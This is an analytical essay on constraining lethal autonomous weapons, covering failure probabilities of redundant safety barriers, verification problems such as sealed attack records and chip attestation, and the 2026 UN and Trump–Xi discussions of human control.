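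Buyers dislike this reply because they pay for a robot that can do more than guard a fence. The reply also depends heavily on the robot staying in the conditions it was tested in. An army that is losing a town will be tempted to send in a robot tested for the desert, even though the test results will not apply there.

Another reply is to choose limits that don't require the robot to recognize anything. An ammunition limit, for example, caps the number of wrongful attacks one robot can make, though it doesn't prevent them. A robot that carries two rockets can make at most two mistaken attacks before someone reloads it, even if its classifier is wrong, its satellite signal is false or its latest update was faulty.

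The ceiling applies to each robot separately, however. If 500 robots carry two rockets each and all have the same faulty update, they could make 1,000 mistaken attacks before anyone reloads. An army that wants a ceiling for the whole force has to limit how many robots operate at once, or update a few at a time and wait between batches.

### When two barriers fail together

Designers can also add barriers, like the two locks on a fuze. If each of two barriers fails once in 100 cases, both fail together once in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01), but only if their failures are independent. The general formula is

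P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails when the first has failed).

The second factor stays at 1% only if whatever caused the first barrier to fail does not affect the second. Suppose the patrol robot may attack only when its camera and its heat sensor both identify an armoured vehicle. Fog can blur an excavator's digging arm in both images, so both sensors may mistake the excavator for an armoured vehicle at the same time.

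Reliability engineers often describe this overlap with a number β (beta), the share of each barrier's failures that come from a cause that defeats every barrier. If each barrier fails at rate *p*, two barriers fail together at a rate of about

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

The table gives the results for barriers that each fail once in 100 cases.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two barriers fail together | Three barriers fail together |
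|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | about 1 in 930 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 200 |

Even if just one failure in ten has a common cause, two barriers fail together about 11 times as often as you would expect from multiplying their failure probabilities. A third barrier then hardly helps, because the common cause makes it fail too.

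Testers cannot find β by testing each barrier separately. They could test both together, but they would need about 30,000 runs without a joint failure to show that joint failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000. They need fewer runs if they deliberately defeat the first barrier and see whether the second holds. About 300 such runs without a failure would support a figure of 1% for the second factor. But the testers have to defeat the first barrier the way fog or an enemy would. Unplugging the camera on a clear night would not show how the heat sensor copes with fog.

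The most useful second barrier therefore measures something unrelated to what the first one measures. A classifier and a four-hour timer, for example, share few causes of failure. A human operator may be less independent than she seems, because she relies on the robot's own camera. If the robot sends her only the words "armoured carrier", she cannot check the classification.

### Compared with a soldier

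Defenders of autonomous weapons also object to the demand for a guarantee, since no army can guarantee that its soldiers won't make mistakes. The American pilots who shot down two U.S. Army helicopters in 1994 were well trained and had looked at their targets. Defenders argue that a robot that makes fewer mistakes than a soldier saves lives even if it makes some.

This test is fair if the army compares total harm, but misleading if it compares only error rates. Suppose soldiers mistake 1 harmless vehicle in 200 for a target, and robots mistake 1 in 1,000. If the soldiers check 1,000 harmless vehicles in a campaign, they will make about five mistakes. Robots that are cheap and can run around the clock might check 20,000 in the same campaign and make about 20 mistakes. Four times as many innocent people would then come under attack, even though the robots' error rate is one-fifth of the soldiers'.

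Copies of the same robot may also share the same mistakes, whereas tired soldiers will probably make unrelated ones. An enemy who discovers one way to fool the robot can use it against every copy until engineers correct the software.

### Why other states cannot simply inspect the software

An army can at least inspect and test a weapon it owns, but a rival state has to take the army's word for the weapon's limits unless the two sides find some way to check them.

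Inspectors could fairly easily enforce a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles, according to *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), a working paper from a group of scientists who favour arms control for robots. Most such vehicles visibly have no room for a person. A treaty that bans autonomous weapons but allows remote-controlled ones is much harder to enforce, because both can use the same sensors, computer and launcher. Converting one into the other could be as simple as flipping a software switch. Gubrud and Altmann consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option.

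Few armies would let inspectors read the patrol robot's software, because it would show an enemy how to fool the robot. Inspectors who did read every line would still have to confirm that the robot was running that software, and the army could install a different version an hour after they left. Testing the robot could not rule out a hidden autonomous mode either. If a secret 64-bit code unlocked that mode, inspectors trying a million codes a second would need more than 500,000 years to try them all.

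Gubrud and Altmann argue that it is easier to catch a violator earlier, because a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive development and testing, which a state would find difficult to hide. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2013 because developers can do much of the work in simulation. It still applies to a large warship or a swarm of hundreds of aircraft, but developers can test a small drone that steers itself only for the last few hundred metres in a field, with a few old cars as targets.

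An agreement can also work without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on blinding lasers and on "dumdum" bullets, which expand in the body, although neither ban has compliance measures. But those weapons are of little value to an army, which might lose a great deal by giving up drones that keep working under jamming. It would therefore have more reason to cheat on a ban on such drones, and to suspect its enemy of cheating.

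### Sealed records of attacks

Since inspectors cannot rule out a hidden mode beforehand, Gubrud and Altmann propose a way to check after an attack whether a person ordered it:

1. The operator's console records the images on the screen, a video of the operator's hands, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. A tamper-proof device calculates a hash of this record, which is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a single bit. The device stores the hash with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its design is public.
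3. The army keeps the record. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attack.
4. A second glass box on the weapon logs each shot and receives the hash from the console.
5. If there is good reason to suspect that an attack was autonomous, the inspectors ask for the record. They check that it matches the hash and that the command came before the shot.

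The design protects military secrets well, and it would stop an army from rewriting a record after journalists start asking questions. It would probably be most valuable to a state that wants to disprove a false accusation.

The record is weaker evidence that a person made the decision. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove who gave a command. They also want the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's recognition, but a video of the commander's hands cannot show whether she thought about what she saw. Jamming could keep the hash from reaching the weapon, which would make a lawful attack look suspicious. The system also covers only registered weapons, so an army could cheat by using undeclared drones. Gubrud and Altmann present the design as a conceptual sketch.

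### Chips that identify their own software

Attestation addresses the problem in hardware. A chip uses a secret key, which nobody is supposed to be able to extract, to sign a report of the software it is running. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how rival states could trust such reports. Each AI chip would have a "guarantee processor" that produces checkable claims about what the chip has done and will do, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it.

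The rivals would first have to trust the design. They could adapt an existing security chip, but manufacturers rush those to market and design them for lower stakes. They could develop a new one together and justify every choice to each other, which would make it harder to hide a back door. Or two blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the outputs differed. The processors would serve as independent barriers, since two rival governments are unlikely to plant the same back door, but both teams could still misread the specification in the same way.

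Engineers can check a processor's logic and software against a specification fairly rigorously. Aarne and Petrie consider physical defences much less suited to formal proof, so the enclosure is a greater worry.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random sample of finished devices, for example 1 in 1,000, in great detail. If a state has slipped *n* compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 63% for 1,000 compromised devices but less than 10% for 100. To have a 95% chance of sampling at least one of 100 compromised devices, inspectors would have to examine about 3% of all devices, or 30 times as many.

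The proposal applies to the most powerful AI chips, and Aarne and Petrie accept that people could probably still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power. It therefore suits a large language model that plans operations from a data centre better than it suits a drone, whose image classifier can run on a cheap chip. A valid report also covers only the chip that signs it. If an army connects a second, unregistered computer to the patrol robot's launcher, the registered chip will still correctly report that it is running approved software.

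### What states agreed in September 2026

States have agreed on a description of the weapons, but not on any of these ways to check each other. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted its final report by consensus. The report contains elements for a future agreement but does not settle whether that agreement would be binding.

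The description is based on capability. According to an automatic transcript on the United Nations website, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said before the group adopted the report that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", not the purpose of its design. A manufacturer therefore could not take the patrol robot out of the class by describing its autonomous mode as a back-up for nights when the radio fails. But this also makes the class depend on a capability that inspectors cannot rule out by looking at software.

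The chair read "specific group of targets" much as the American directive does. A weapon falls outside the class if its users select a particular formation, but not if they specify only a type of target.

The chair listed the other elements at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Complying with the law that applies in armed conflict requires control and human judgement. States should reduce risks at several stages of a weapon's life, and users must be able to understand its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The elements also include measures on responsibility.

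The text lacks several of the elements that matter most for built-in constraints. France's delegate said the group still had to discuss legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, the technical details of testing, and how accountability would work in practice. The American delegate also listed the review of modified weapons as unfinished work. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) criticises the removal of references to design and development and says that states including Russia and the United States weakened the text. Because built-in limits are a matter of design, the text offers less on them than on how soldiers use the weapon.

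Turkey joined the consensus but recorded its own interpretation. It said that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not require constant, direct human control. It added that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. If other states take the same view, a future agreement would not give inspectors access to the software.

### What states refused in November

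The full conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a set of rules. The proposal failed, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision.

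Much of the argument was over the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports the conference president telling reporters that some delegations would not accept it. The expert group will instead "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group can also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, so the conference postponed that question.

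About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. In September Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

Some observers now want to negotiate outside the convention, so that no single state has a veto. The Ottawa landmine ban was negotiated that way, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. The states that build the most advanced autonomous weapons might likewise stay out of a treaty on them.

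### The Red Cross, the United States, China and India

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that prohibits the most unacceptable autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the ICRC, with the UN's support, would prohibit weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that deliberately target people.

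A ban on unpredictable weapons would need a numerical limit, or at least a test, because every weapon is unpredictable to some extent. States would have to decide whether a robot that mistakes 1 tractor in 1,000 for a tank counts as unpredictable. A ban on targeting people is easier to state, and designers could comply by leaving people out of the weapon's target library. This ban would still permit an attack on a vehicle with people inside. Inspectors would also have as much trouble checking the library as any other software.

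The United States praised the September report but wants the next stage to clarify how existing law applies, with more meetings and subgroups for technical questions. Its delegate proposed that states voluntarily describe how they carry out their legal obligations, partly to build confidence. Such exchanges could spread good testing methods, but they would not let a rival confirm that an American robot has the limits its makers describe.

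China's short statement welcomed the report, supported continuing to develop rules within the convention, and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. A more revealing Chinese paper, from 2022, had proposed to prohibit only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Their basic characteristics, as listed in the paper, include that nobody can intervene at any point during the task and that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. If a weapon must have every listed characteristic to be prohibited, a working stop button could exempt it, even if the crew never had time to press it.

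India supported further deliberation but did not call for treaty negotiations. It wanted the group to compare how states apply the agreed elements at home. It opposed parallel talks elsewhere and rules that might stigmatise new technology. *Rules about LAWS*, a Hindustan Times opinion article by the retired Indian colonel DPK Pillay, argues that a state cannot shape international testing standards for systems it cannot evaluate itself, and that India should build its own test ranges. His point applies to most of the convention's members, which would have to rely on evidence from the manufacturer or another government even if a treaty gave them the right to inspect.

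### Trump, Xi and "major military actions"

On 20 November, as the Geneva conference neared its end, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, who had just met in Shenzhen, had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. He said they also agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

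Sky News Arabia points out that Bessent gave no details of a written agreement, a definition of major operations or a way to verify compliance. It also warns that an officer might rubber-stamp the machine's recommendation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

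Presidents Biden and Xi set a precedent in November 2024 when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the commitment and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. This commitment is also hard to verify, but it concerns one kind of decision that both sides can recognise.

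"Major military actions" could cover many decisions or very few. One patrol robot's attack on an armoured carrier would probably not count as major. A general could also meet a requirement for human involvement in launching an offensive by approving it, then send in thousands of robots that choose their own targets.
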